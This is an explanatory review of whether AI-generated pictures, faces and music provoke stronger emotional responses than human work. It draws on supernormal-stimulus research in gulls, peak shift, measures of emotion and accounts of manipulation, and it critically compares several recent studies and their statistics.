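# Does generative AI produce emotional superstimuli? The evidence and the risk of manipulation

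## What a superstimulus is and how emotional responses are measured

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is a stimulus whose exaggerated features draw a stronger response than the natural or ordinary stimulus does. The idea comes from research on animal behaviour in the mid-twentieth century, when the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that some birds preferred painted rods and oversized dummy eggs to their natural counterparts. Writers have since applied the term to sweets, pornography and television, and lately to the output of generative AI, which is trained on large collections of human work to produce pictures, music, text and conversation.

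Such a system can cheaply make thousands of versions of a picture or message, and its operator can keep those that score best on an optimisation target, a measured quantity such as clicks, ratings or time spent. Experiments are needed to establish whether the results move people more than human work does. Four separate facts bear on the answer: who made the work, who the audience thinks made it, what the maker optimised it for, and whether it harms the audience. For example, a reader may respond to a poem's words or to the name printed under it, and neither response necessarily harms the reader.

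### The gull chick and the painted rod

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip, and the parent brings up food. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), Tinbergen argued that an inborn response like this depends on only a few features of the object, which he called sign stimuli, and that their effects add together. Male sticklebacks, for instance, attacked crude models with a red belly far more than lifelike models without one. If a few features produce most of the response, an experimenter can build an object that has them in a stronger form than any real animal does.

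Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported such an object in 1950, a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip. They did not test its advantage statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009) did, with a closely related gull, in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so that none had seen a parent, and showed each of them the rod and two card models, one of an adult head in profile and one of the bill from below. In 30 seconds, the chicks pecked the rod 21.74 times on average, the head 17.13 times and the underside of the bill 16.23 times. The low score for the underside is evidence against Tinbergen and Perdeck's idea that the rod works because it resembles the bill as a crouching chick first sees it, from below.

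Ross-Smith then tested the rod's features separately. When she added white stripes to the ordinary card head, pecking rose from 10.41 to 17.09. A longer bill (11.05) or a thinner one (10.50) made almost no difference. In a further experiment, a long, thin, red bill without stripes drew fewer pecks than the ordinary head. Pecking was highest at a thickness of about 3 to 4.5 millimetres. Exaggeration therefore works only for some features, and only within limits.

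The rod's advantage also depended on which other models the chicks were shown. When most of the others were close to the ordinary head, the rod received 20.91 pecks and the head 10.41. When most of them had several of the rod's features, the scores were 21.95 and 20.09, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap narrowed because pecks at the head nearly doubled, while pecks at the rod hardly changed. Ross-Smith suggests that the more attractive set made the chicks peck more in general, and Tinbergen had warned in 1948 that an animal may respond more to a weak dummy after seeing a strong one. The same problem can arise when people judge AI and human work in one sitting.

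In Tinbergen's first experiment with coloured patches, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at the red one. He later blamed his procedure, since he had shown the red patch more often than the others, and he adjusted the data. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, describes how ten Cate noticed discrepancies between the old data sheets and the published accounts. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran the experiment both ways. When they showed red more often, the chicks lost interest in it and it did not come first. Red did come first when they showed every model equally often, which confirmed the preference Tinbergen had reported without ever running that version of the experiment.

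### Peak shift

The gull chicks had no training, but training can produce a similar effect. When an animal learns that it is rewarded for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one, it often responds most strongly to a new stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one in the same way as the rewarded one does, but by more. Psychologists call this peak shift.

*Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) sets out the usual explanation. When an animal learns to respond to a stimulus or to ignore it, that learning spreads to similar stimuli. Suppose an animal earns food for responding to a tone of 1,000 hertz but not to one of 950. Let its tendency to respond have a strength of 1 at 1,000 hertz and fall away in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 hertz. Let its tendency not to respond follow a curve of the same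 shape, centred on 950 hertz, with a peak strength of 0.7. The net tendency to respond is then 0.58 (1.00 minus 0.42) at 1,000 hertz and 0.66 (0.92 minus 0.26) at 1,020 hertz, so the animal responds more to the new tone than to the one that earned it food. By 1,100 hertz the net tendency has dropped to 0.13. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* gives the everyday example of a caricature of Richard Nixon, which looks more like him than his real face does because it exaggerates whatever distinguishes his face from the average one.

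*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found no difference in principle between peak shift and the supernormal effect. It also found that responses rise furthest above the familiar level when the stimulus becomes more intense, and much less when the same amount of stimulation is rearranged. Making a picture brighter or music louder is an easy way to get a bigger reaction, so a fair comparison has to hold brightness and volume constant.

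Peak shift, which is easy to produce in animals, is hard to produce in people. People who learn to separate two similar shades tend to form a rule, such as "the bluer one belongs on the right", and then do best with the most extreme shades, where the rule is easiest to apply. Lee and Livesey had volunteers sort patterns of coloured circles. Volunteers who could use their rule on every test trial did steadily better as the patterns became more extreme, as expected of people following a rule. Those who could use it on only half the trials showed a peak shift. People seem to have an animal-like mechanism that explicit reasoning usually masks. But these were sorting tasks that did not involve emotion.

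### From animals to people

The best-known attempt to extend the idea to people is a 2009 book by the Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, her summary of the book, she argues that human instincts for food, sex and territory evolved in a world without sugary drinks, pornography or mass propaganda, and that these now trigger those instincts more strongly than anything in nature did. She partly blames supernormal stimuli for obesity, television addiction and the scale of modern wars.

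The argument extends from animals to people by analogy. A sugary drink is sweeter than fruit, but it is also cheap, easy to get and heavily advertised, and sales figures alone can't show how much each of these contributes to its popularity. An experiment like the one on gulls would vary one feature in steps, hold the rest constant and look for a response above the natural level. Some research on people comes closer to this. Ross-Smith cites a 2006 paper by Costa and Corazza as evidence that people prefer exaggerated physical features. That preference falls far short of showing that a film, a song or a chatbot affects a person as the rod affects a chick, though Mishra, in *Irresistible by Design*, already makes that claim about AI companions.

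Biologists have often described the begging calls of cuckoo chicks as supernormal because foster parents work so hard to feed them. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports an experiment that played such calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The researchers expected the swallows to bring more food, but the males brought less. Since a plausible superstimulus can fail to produce the expected response even in birds, proposed superstimuli for people are best treated as hypotheses to test case by case.

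### Measuring an emotional response

Human feelings are harder to measure than pecks. Researchers commonly describe feelings using two dimensions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Terror and elation are both high in arousal, but terror is unpleasant and elation is pleasant. Contentment is pleasant and calm.

The simplest way to measure an emotional response is to ask people what they feel. In *The Eye is Listening*, Gingras, Marin and colleagues (2015) had 30 people rate 80 six-second clips of Romantic piano trios on two seven-point scales, one from "very calm" to "very aroused" and the other from "very unpleasant" to "very pleasant". Self-report is the most direct measure of valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. But people use scales differently and may report what they think they ought to feel, especially if they know or guess that a machine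 made the work.

Bodily measures are harder to fake. Gingras and colleagues played the same clips to 30 other people and recorded their pupils, which were wider during clips that the first group had rated as more arousing or more tense. People cannot suppress this widening at will. But pupils also widen with mental effort, and they respond most strongly to light. A change in illumination can alter their width by up to 4 millimetres, whereas mental events seldom alter it by more than 0.5 millimetres, so a slightly darker picture could be mistaken for a more exciting one. Music avoids that problem, though Gingras and colleagues still had to equalise the loudness of their clips. The link between arousal and pupil width was also weaker when listeners particularly liked the music, so pupil width is not a simple measure of excitement, and even less so of enjoyment.

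Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands of the hand become more active, usually a second or more after the event. It tracks arousal but barely distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant emotion, so a threat and a kiss can both raise it. The late positive potential is a brain wave that scalp electrodes detect from about 0.4 seconds after a picture appears. It is larger for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, and it also grows when a picture matters to the viewer's task. A larger wave is good evidence that a picture has held the viewer's attention, but it indicates little about what they felt and nothing about what they will do next.

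### How large is a difference?

Researchers usually compare results from different scales using the standardised effect size, written d (or g, a version corrected for small samples). It is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.

For example, in Ross-Smith's first experiment the rod drew 4.61 more pecks than the head. Her figures imply a standard deviation of about 6.3 pecks, so d is 4.61 divided by 6.3, or roughly 0.7. If the scores follow bell curves, a random score from the rod trials would be higher than a random score from the head trials about 70 per cent of the time. If the chicks had varied more, with a standard deviation of 23 pecks, the same difference would give a d of only 0.2. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and a d of 0.8 is large.

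The same calculation gives d values of about 1.8 and 0.3 for her two other comparisons of rod and head. The effect of one superstimulus, on one island in one season, thus ranged from small to very large, which is a reason for caution about any single figure from an AI experiment. Nor does d measure importance, since a small effect on a billion people may matter more than a large one in a laboratory.

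### When AI output would count as a superstimulus

The gull experiments suggest three tests for calling a piece of AI output an emotional superstimulus.

1. **Strength.** It draws a stronger response than matched human work. The match has to cover subject, length, brightness or loudness, and also quality, because a polished AI picture will beat a careless snapshot without being a superstimulus in any useful sense.
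2. **Cause.** The stronger response comes from the work and not from beliefs about it. An incubator chick has no opinion about who made the rod; a human audience usually has one about who made a song. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of origin, the difference between AI and human work when the audience is not told which is which. They need to keep it apart from the effect of the label, the difference when the same work carries an "AI" or a "human" tag.
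3. **Worth.** The response outruns what the thing is worth to the person. The rod never feeds the chick. Among people this is the hardest test to apply, because a strong response can be exactly what they came for: someone who weeps at a requiem has not been cheated. Evidence would have to come from outside the response itself, for instance from lost sleep, neglected friends or a considered wish to have spent the time differently.

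Researchers running these tests must also decide which response to count. Ross-Smith cites an experiment by Conover and Miller in which gull chicks pecked vigorously at rods but stayed nearly silent, although they called to models that looked like a parent. The rod was the stronger stimulus when measured by pecks, but not by calls.

In people, too, arousal, liking, persuasion and compulsive use do not always occur together. A photograph of a wound is arousing, though hardly anyone likes it, while a lullaby is well liked and calming. A table of figures can change a voter's mind without stirring any feeling, and a gambler may keep playing long after the pleasure has gone. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found a biological basis for the difference between enjoying something and pursuing it. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, still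 showed the facial signs of enjoying sugar but made no effort to eat. High ratings for an AI song are therefore not evidence that people will listen to it compulsively.

### Emotional influence and manipulation

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it, instead of giving them reasons they could weigh. Emotion by itself does not make influence manipulative. A truthful photograph of a famine arouses pity, which is a fitting response and helps the viewer see a reason to give. A charity that staged the same photograph would be exploiting that pity.

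Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation wrong. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that ought to govern them, for example by stoking more fear than the danger warrants. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum emphasized concealment in their account of online manipulation, in which the target does not notice that someone is exploiting a weakness. But a guilt trip can work even when its target recognizes it. Moti Gorin argued in 2014 that people can manipulate others even with true statements and good arguments, if they choose them only because they work and would as readily have used bad ones.

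Gorin's point applies closely to automated selection. A company that keeps whichever message gets the most clicks will keep both sound reasons and tricks, even if nobody there intends to deceive. The optimisation target is therefore better evidence of the risk than the tone of any one message.

A superstimulus and manipulation can each occur without the other. A horror film may frighten its audience more than most real events do, but the audience has consented to being frightened. A short, flat message warning that a bank account will close tonight can manipulate its reader while arousing very little emotion.

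## AI-generated pictures tested against standard emotional photographs

To produce emotions reliably in their studies, psychologists have assembled libraries of photographs over several decades, from romantic couples to mutilated bodies, and asked volunteers to rate how each one made them feel. These libraries are a demanding standard for AI-generated pictures because researchers usually pick the photographs that have drawn strong reactions before. But looking at pictures in a laboratory affects people's emotions only modestly. In one analysis of experiments that tried to improve people's mood, positive feeling rose from 2.72 to 3.01 on a five-point scale.

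### 847 pictures for twelve emotional categories

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images* (Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 AI-generated pictures on 2,470 people from 58 countries. The pictures covered 11 emotions, such as awe, craving and disgust, and one neutral category.

The team used ChatGPT 4o to write a prompt from each of 284 photographs that had drawn strong reactions in earlier studies and 78 neutral ones. They then fed the prompts to image generators, mainly Midjourney and Freepik. They often had to correct hands and faces or remove stray details, such as a second medal around a winner's neck. They made 310 pictures this way and another 136 from their own ideas. From these they chose 20 for each category, based on the quality of each picture and how well it fitted the definition of the emotion.

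The team then adapted some of the pictures to different parts of the world, and researchers from those regions reviewed the results. The team corrected 81 pictures, about a third of them, after the first round of reviews, and 45 of 120 after a second round for India and Arabic-speaking countries. Reviewers complained that pictures of Africa often emphasised poverty, and some found the added traditional clothing or flowers forced. The finished library therefore reflects a good deal of human judgement as well as the generators' output.

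In the first of six studies, 589 people each saw 12 of the original photographs and 12 AI pictures made from descriptions of such photographs. The pictures appeared in random order for four seconds each. After each one, participants rated how strongly they felt each emotion, from 1 to 7. The researchers had invited them to help develop a new image library and explained the full purpose only at the end.

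On the emotion that each picture was meant to arouse, the AI pictures averaged 4.75 and the photographs 4.67, a d of 0.03. The results for single emotions varied more:

| Intended emotion | AI pictures | Photographs | Difference | d | Smallest difference people notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 5.08 | 4.53 | +0.55 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Awe | 4.97 | 4.59 | +0.38 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Nurturant love | 4.70 | 4.39 | +0.31 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
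| Craving | 5.38 | 5.13 | +0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Joy | 4.78 | 4.55 | +0.23 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Attachment love | 3.73 | 3.52 | +0.21 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Fear | 4.76 | 4.66 | +0.10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Neutral | 4.63 | 4.61 | +0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Excitement | 4.12 | 4.14 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Sadness | 4.96 | 5.17 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| Anger | 4.80 | 5.06 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.41 |
| Disgust | 5.10 | 5.39 | −0.28 | −0.14 | 0.45 |

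The last column comes from a second task, in which participants saw matching pictures side by side and said whether one aroused much less, slightly less, the same, slightly more or much more of the emotion than the other. Behnke and colleagues then took the pairs that people called slightly different and averaged the gaps between their earlier ratings of the two pictures. This average estimates the smallest difference that a person notices. As an effect size, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.29, depending on what people were rating. The team treats these figures as rough benchmarks, since people had often given slightly different ratings even to pairs they called "the same".

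By this standard, most of the differences between AI pictures and photographs are too small to notice. The overall difference is 0.07 points, less than a quarter of the 0.32 points needed on average for people to notice. Only the differences in amusement and awe are clearly above their thresholds, while those for the two kinds of love are almost exactly at theirs. AI pictures scored lower on sadness, anger and disgust, but by less than people would notice. When people compared the pictures side by side, their most common answer was that both had the same effect.

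These averages treat every rating as separate evidence, although each person gave many ratings and each picture received many. Behnke and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between pictures, which better indicates whether a result would hold for new ones. In that model only arousal differed clearly, with the AI pictures scoring 0.12 points higher (plausible range 0.01 to 0.22). That is about half the difference people notice, and neither kind of picture was very exciting, since both averaged little more than 2 out of 7 for arousal. For the intended emotion the difference was 0.06 points (−0.17 to 0.28). The model pooled all the emotions, so only the simpler averages support the advantages for amusement and awe.

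In the second study, about three-quarters of the pictures came from the team's own ideas, and the average for all the pictures was 4.78, almost the same as for the copies. This suggests that copying the subjects of strong photographs may not have limited the AI pictures much, but different people rated the second set, and no photographs appeared beside it.

Cultural tailoring added little. About 1,000 people saw some pictures adapted to their own region and others adapted to a different one. The matching pictures scored 4.70 on the intended emotion and the others 4.61, a difference of d = 0.05. The gain remained in the fuller model, but it was less than a third of the size people notice. Changing the sex or age of the people in the pictures made no clear difference. Tailoring by region is crude, however, because it uses only a rough idea of where the viewer lives. These experiments did not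 test pictures built around a viewer's own child or phobia, which might have a much stronger effect.

### Brain waves and pupils

In *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded brain waves, pupil width and ratings. Their 109 participants, mostly students, did not know that AI had generated some of the pictures. The team paired each AI picture with a photograph of similar content and equalised brightness across all the pictures.

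The first of the experiment's two versions used 60 pairs, with AI pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. The second used 120 pairs, with AI pictures from a later generator, Stable Cascade. In both, Gilbert and colleagues measured how consistently the pleasant and unpleasant pictures drew a stronger response than the neutral ones. They expressed this as a correlation, r, where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means a perfectly consistent one.

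The late positive potential, the brain wave that grows when a picture holds attention, had an r of 0.74 for the photographs and 0.52 for the AI pictures in the first version, and 0.79 and 0.63 in the second. The gap was wider for pupils, on which the AI pictures had almost no effect in the first version (0.03, against 0.55 for the photographs) and a larger effect in the second (0.59 against 0.76). Gilbert and colleagues partly blame the first result on a black background, which made the pupils shrink sharply whenever a picture appeared. Arousal ratings hardly differed, at 0.85 and 0.92 for the photographs and 0.87 in both versions for the AI pictures.

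The AI pictures came close to the photographs in the emotions people reported, but produced weaker responses on two of the bodily measures. The weaker brain-wave result is partly due to the neutral pictures. In both versions, neutral AI pictures produced a larger wave than neutral photographs, which narrowed the gap between responses to neutral and emotional AI pictures. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that neutral AI scenes may be more engaging, and recommend comparing what the pictures contain. Small errors in the AI pictures might also be responsible, since an oddly shaped chair can hold attention without stirring emotion.

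Gilbert's results are poor evidence about current systems because both generators are old by 2026 standards. Stable Diffusion 2.1 dates from 2022 and Stable Cascade from early 2024, and Behnke and colleagues saw a noticeable improvement in their own pictures between April 2024 and August 2025.

Later work by the same research group doesn't settle whether AI pictures produce stronger responses than photographs. For *Neural Responses to Natural Versus AI-generated Affective Images*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 28 people as they looked at 60 photographs and 60 matching AI pictures. A program trained to recognise the emotional category of the photographs from activity in the visual cortex also worked for the AI pictures, and one trained on the AI pictures worked for the photographs. These preliminary results suggest that the two kinds of picture produce similar patterns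 of activity, but they don't show which produces more activity. *Concept2Brain* (Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts the brain's electrical response to a picture or a text. Such predictions could serve as an optimisation target, whereas the pictures described so far came from generators that nobody had tuned to produce a response.

### Unpleasant pictures

In *Beyond traditional stimuli*, Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026) focused on negative emotions, which matter most for research on trauma and depression. They generated 100 distressing scenes, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and 100 neutral ones. Three groups totalling 146 people in Hong Kong rated the pictures on nine-point scales. The distressing pictures averaged between 2.54 and 2.73 for valence, where 1 is very negative, and between 5.10 and 5.24 for arousal. The neutral ones averaged about 5.7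 for valence and 3.5 for arousal.

Chiu and colleagues describe these figures as close to the published averages for photographs. However, their participants did not rate any standard photographs alongside the AI pictures, and ratings depend heavily on what else people see. One neutral picture scored 7.76 for valence, well into the pleasant range, and the team suspects that it scored higher because other pictures in the set were grim. Ross-Smith saw a similar effect in gull chicks. *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research* describes a study that avoided this problem by showing each of 731 participants a single AI-generated face.

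Many of the pictures in Chiu's experiments were visibly artificial, with blurred backgrounds or objects of the wrong size. Thirty participants mentioned without being asked that they had recognised the pictures as AI-generated, and their ratings looked similar to everyone else's. A picture apparently does not have to pass for a photograph to disturb people, at least when they see it for only a few seconds.

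### Preference for unlabelled AI art

AI pictures have done better in studies of art, which usually measure liking. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, published in January 2025, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues paired 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with pictures in the same painters' styles from DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The 127 participants chose the picture they liked more in each pair. They did not know that AI had made any of the pictures, so the result reflects differences between the pictures rather than attitudes toward AI.

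Participants chose the AI picture more often than chance (d = 0.48). This d is the difference between the average person's rate of choosing AI pictures and 50%, divided by how much that rate varied between people. It shows a fairly consistent preference but does not measure how much more people enjoyed the AI pictures.

Another 137 people, who knew that one picture in each pair was computer-generated, tried to identify it. They did slightly better than chance (d = 0.31). The more the first group favoured the AI picture in a pair, the more easily the second group tended to identify it (r = 0.42). People therefore did not prefer DALL·E 2's pictures because they mistook them for human paintings. Something visible in the pictures seems to have made them both more attractive and easier to recognise as AI-generated.

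Grassini and Koivisto (2024) found a larger difference in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias toward AI-generated artworks*. They showed 201 British adults 20 pictures from Midjourney and 20 human works in the same five styles, including Impressionism, Cubism and traditional Japanese art. The AI pictures scored higher than the human works for liking (59.2 versus 47.3) and positive emotion (52.2 versus 42.3).

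Grassini and Koivisto found a large difference in liking, with a d of about 0.9 if we divide the average difference by the spread of the scores, as in the gull example. They report 1.48 because they divided it by the spread of the differences between each person's two scores. Participants knew that AI was involved because they were asked to guess who had made each picture. They could not tell the two kinds apart, but they liked a picture less the more strongly they suspected AI had made it.

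Grassini and Koivisto warn against treating this as a fair comparison, because they reran their prompts until Midjourney produced an acceptable image but chose the human works from an internet search without considering how attractive they were.

### AI faces

The earliest evidence that people might prefer AI pictures to real ones came from faces. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported in 2022 that people rated AI-generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones. A year later, in *AI Hyperrealism*, Elizabeth Miller of the Australian National University and her colleagues found that people judged White AI faces to be human more often than real White faces. The 124 participants judged 66 per cent of the AI faces to be human and only 51 per cent of the real ones, according to Biometric Update's *Study finds people believe AI-generated faces are real, especially white ones*. The AI faces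 came from StyleGAN2, a generator trained mostly on White faces.

In a second experiment, with 610 people, Miller and her colleagues looked for the cause. PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (2023) reports that the AI faces were more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, but less memorable. Miller explains this with the theory that people store faces in a kind of mental space, with similar faces close together. In this theory, average faces lie in the crowded centre, where they seem familiar but are easily confused with one another, and distinctive faces lie further out.

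These AI faces succeeded by having little that set them apart, which is almost the opposite of the exaggeration that makes the painted rod and the caricature work. Judging a face to be real or trustworthy is also different from feeling an emotion. The finding matters more for fraud, because a swindler may need only a forgettable face that people trust.

Findings on newer generators are mixed. In an experiment reported by Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 people sorted 96 real and AI-generated faces with 58.4 per cent accuracy. Faces from a newer type of generator seemed less realistic to them than faces from an older type, yet people still trusted AI faces more than real ones, a result also covered by Polskie Radio's *People trust AI-generated faces more than real ones, study finds* (2026). Greater trust therefore doesn't seem to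 require greater realism. However, Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), which describes tests on 125 people, 36 of them exceptionally good at recognising faces, concludes that faces from the most advanced systems have become harder to detect.

### Selection, image quality and typicality

The AI pictures fell short of the human work in Gilbert's brain-wave data but had a large advantage in Grassini and Koivisto's ratings, with the other results in between. Much of this variation follows how researchers chose the human work. Behnke's photographs had already drawn strong reactions from other viewers, and Gilbert's came mostly from a standard library. The AI pictures did as well as these photographs or worse. Van Hees and colleagues left out each painter's famous works, and acknowledge that this might have favoured the AI. Grassini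 and Koivisto did not consider the appeal of the human works at all, and found the largest gap. Four studies that measured different things can't prove that selection explains the results, but it is a simpler explanation than any special power in the AI pictures. A fairer test would allow the AI and the human creators the same number of attempts and have the same judges choose the best from each.

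However, people who use these systems also select from what they generate. Chiu and colleagues could often generate a picture in less than a minute, and the results varied widely. In one of their groups, the average arousal ratings of distressing pictures ranged from 3.50 to 7.18. Keeping only the pictures at the top of that range would raise arousal ratings by far more than the 0.12 points, on a shorter scale, that separated AI pictures from photographs in Behnke's model. Photographs vary as well, but producing a hundred more of them takes much longer. People who post AI pictures online can select them in the same way, using clicks as a guide.

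Image quality probably contributes to these results. Some photographs in the standard libraries date from the 1980s and 1990s and look dated. Grassini and Koivisto found that AI art tended to be sharper and brighter than photographs of paintings, and added random noise to reduce the difference. Van Hees and colleagues showed every work at only 200 by 200 pixels, which may have hidden the real paintings' texture. But when they adjusted for brightness, contrast and the variety of pixel values, the link between preference and detection stayed at 0.42, so more complex features must explain it. Quality also doesn't explain why the results differ by emotion. If sharper pictures simply had more impact, Behnke's AI pictures should have done better than the photographs on disgust and sadness, but they did worse.

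The remaining explanation is typicality, the tendency to like things that resemble what one already knows. It fits the findings on faces well, but the evidence for art is older and weaker. In *AI Art Neural Constellation*, Khan, Kim and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 3,200 works from eight early generators and found that people liked the works more when they looked closer to human art. These generators often produced deformed and twisted figures, so the finding may show little more than that people dislike botched pictures. Van Hees and colleagues suggest that DALL·E 2 learned from art that was already popular and so reproduced what people like about it. Pictures could be typical in that sense and still look recognisably AI-made, but their experiment did not measure typicality.

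### Why pleasant emotions gain more

In Behnke's first study, the AI pictures did better than the photographs on all but one of the pleasant emotions and worse on three of the four unpleasant ones. Behnke and colleagues mainly blame the filters that companies build into image generators, which blocked both the extreme injuries found in the photograph libraries and milder scenes such as street fights. Chiu and colleagues ran into similar limits on violence and gore. Some later generators had less strict filters, and Behnke's team used them to produce stronger disgust pictures. The versions showing adults averaged 5.72 in the final study, compared with 5.39 for the disgust photographs in the first, although the scenes and raters differed.

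There was also more room to improve on the photographs for pleasant emotions. The standard libraries contain more unpleasant pictures than pleasant ones, and the unpleasant ones are more varied. In the first study, the photographs for disgust, sadness and anger all averaged more than 5, while those for amusement, awe, joy and both kinds of love averaged less than 4.6. Craving is an exception, because its photographs already averaged 5.13 and the AI pictures still did better.

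Another possibility is that the generators make everything too pretty. Behnke and colleagues noticed that every face came out highly attractive, and they had trouble producing a plain one. Attractive faces might make a picture of joy more effective but a picture of grief less so. They can't explain the gains for awe and craving, though, since the typical pictures in those categories didn't include people.

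The filters have the most direct support of these explanations and are also the easiest to change. A company can relax them, and users can switch to a generator with few. The weaker results for sadness and anger are therefore not a reliable guide to how distressing AI pictures could be.

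## AI-generated soundtracks and mood music

People often play music to change their mood, and film-makers use it to change the mood of an audience that is mostly watching the film. Generators such as Suno and Stable Audio can produce a finished recording for either purpose from a short written description. Comparing AI-generated music with human music is harder than comparing AI-generated images with human-made ones, because two recordings that fit the same description can differ in tempo, melody, instruments and production all at once.

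### Fourteen videos with three kinds of soundtrack

The main evidence that AI music might be more stimulating than human music is an experiment run in Barcelona in the spring of 2024 and reported in *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025). The researchers replaced the sound of 14 short videos, including a wildlife documentary, a film trailer and an ice-cream advert, with new music at equal loudness. Of the 88 people who watched all 14 videos, 29 heard human film music, 29 heard AI music made from detailed prompts, and 30 heard AI music made from simple prompts.

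To find suitable music, the team first had 10 other people watch the videos in silence, rate how pleasant and how arousing each one was, name the emotion that suited it best, and suggest keywords and a musical style. For the human soundtracks, ChatGPT-4 searched a database of 110 film-music excerpts for the one whose emotion ratings came closest to the video's. For the detailed prompts, ChatGPT-4 turned the keywords and styles into a musical description, which the team entered into Stable Audio. The simple prompts used only the emotion ratings.

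After each video, the participants rated their own feelings, how well the music fitted, and how familiar it sounded. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the kind of music had no effect.

| Measure | Human music | AI, detailed prompts | AI, simple prompts | Clear differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil width (mm) | 4.20 | 4.37 | 4.31 | Both AI groups wider than human (p < 0.001) |
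| Blinks per minute | 14.1 | 16.8 | 11.6 | Only between the two AI groups (p = 0.002) |
| Skin resistance (thousand ohms) | 345 | 439 | 287 | Detailed prompts higher than both others (p < 0.001) |
| Valence (1–9) | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.48 | None (p = 0.955) |
| Arousal (1–9) | 4.93 | 5.40 | 5.56 | Both AI groups higher than human (p = 0.004 and p < 0.001) |
| Fit with the video (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.76 | 3.43 | Detailed prompts higher than human (p = 0.007) and simple prompts (p < 0.001) |
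| Familiarity (1–5) | 3.31 | 3.13 | 3.00 | Both AI groups lower than human (p = 0.009 and p < 0.001) |

People who heard AI music reported slightly more arousal than people who heard human music (d of about 0.2 for the detailed prompts and 0.3 for the simple ones). They felt no better or worse, and the kind of soundtrack did not clearly affect which emotion they named. Fišer and colleagues suggest that the pictures may have mattered more than the music.

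The bodily measures conflict. People who heard music from the detailed prompts had wider pupils and reported more arousal than those who heard human music, but they also had the highest skin resistance (the lowest conductance) of the three groups, which is a sign of calm. The wider pupils may not reflect excitement, since the AI music sounded less familiar and, as Fišer and colleagues suggest, may have taken more mental effort to process. The researchers did not ask participants whether they had heard the film excerpts before.

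Each person heard only one kind of soundtrack, so the team had to compare pupil width and skin resistance between different people, and both vary greatly for reasons unrelated to music. Among those who heard human music, the standard deviation of skin resistance was 449,000 ohms, more than the average. The team also appears to have counted each of the 1,232 viewings as separate evidence, since 88 personal averages could hardly produce a test statistic as large as the one for skin resistance (H = 71.4). Each person contributed 14 viewings, so a few people with naturally wide pupils or dry hands could create an apparently strong result. The published standard deviations for pupil width can't be right, because they are 6 to 7 millimetres around an average of just over 4, so there is no way to calculate a reliable effect size (d) for the pupils.

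The comparison also favoured the AI because Stable Audio made new music for each video, while the human tracks came from other films and were only the nearest match among 110. This probably explains why the music from detailed prompts fitted best. It explains the results for the simple prompts less fully, since those prompts used much the same information as the search for human music. Their music fitted the videos no better than the human tracks did, yet it received the highest arousal ratings. The nearest human track may still have been calmer than the video required, or the AI music may have been faster or busier. Fišer and colleagues plan to commission composers for a more direct comparison.

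Petrova (2025) covered several of these limitations in *Scientists discover our bodies react differently to AI-generated music*, but anyone who read only the headline would expect a much firmer result.

### Calming and energising music

In an MIT Media Lab study, *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026) played four one-minute instrumental pieces to 152 people online. Two pieces were meant to calm listeners and two to energise them. In each pair, one came from Suno and the other was commissioned from a producer at Myndstream, a wellness music company. The researchers gave Suno and the producer the same brief, which for the calming pair asked for soft piano and gentle harmonies. They used Suno's first output unedited.

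One group saw correct labels, another saw the "AI" and "human" labels swapped, and a third saw no labels and had to guess which pieces were AI-generated. Everyone then chose which piece in each pair they preferred and which better conveyed the intended mood. *Exploring Listeners' Perceptions of AI-Generated and Human-Composed Music for Functional Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the number of people who made each choice. A few people chose neither piece or gave an unclear answer.

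| Labels | Music | Preferred AI | Preferred human | AI more effective | Human more effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Calming | 35 | 15 | 26 | 22 |
| None | Energising | 20 | 30 | 6 | 42 |
| True | Calming | 21 | 22 | 18 | 25 |
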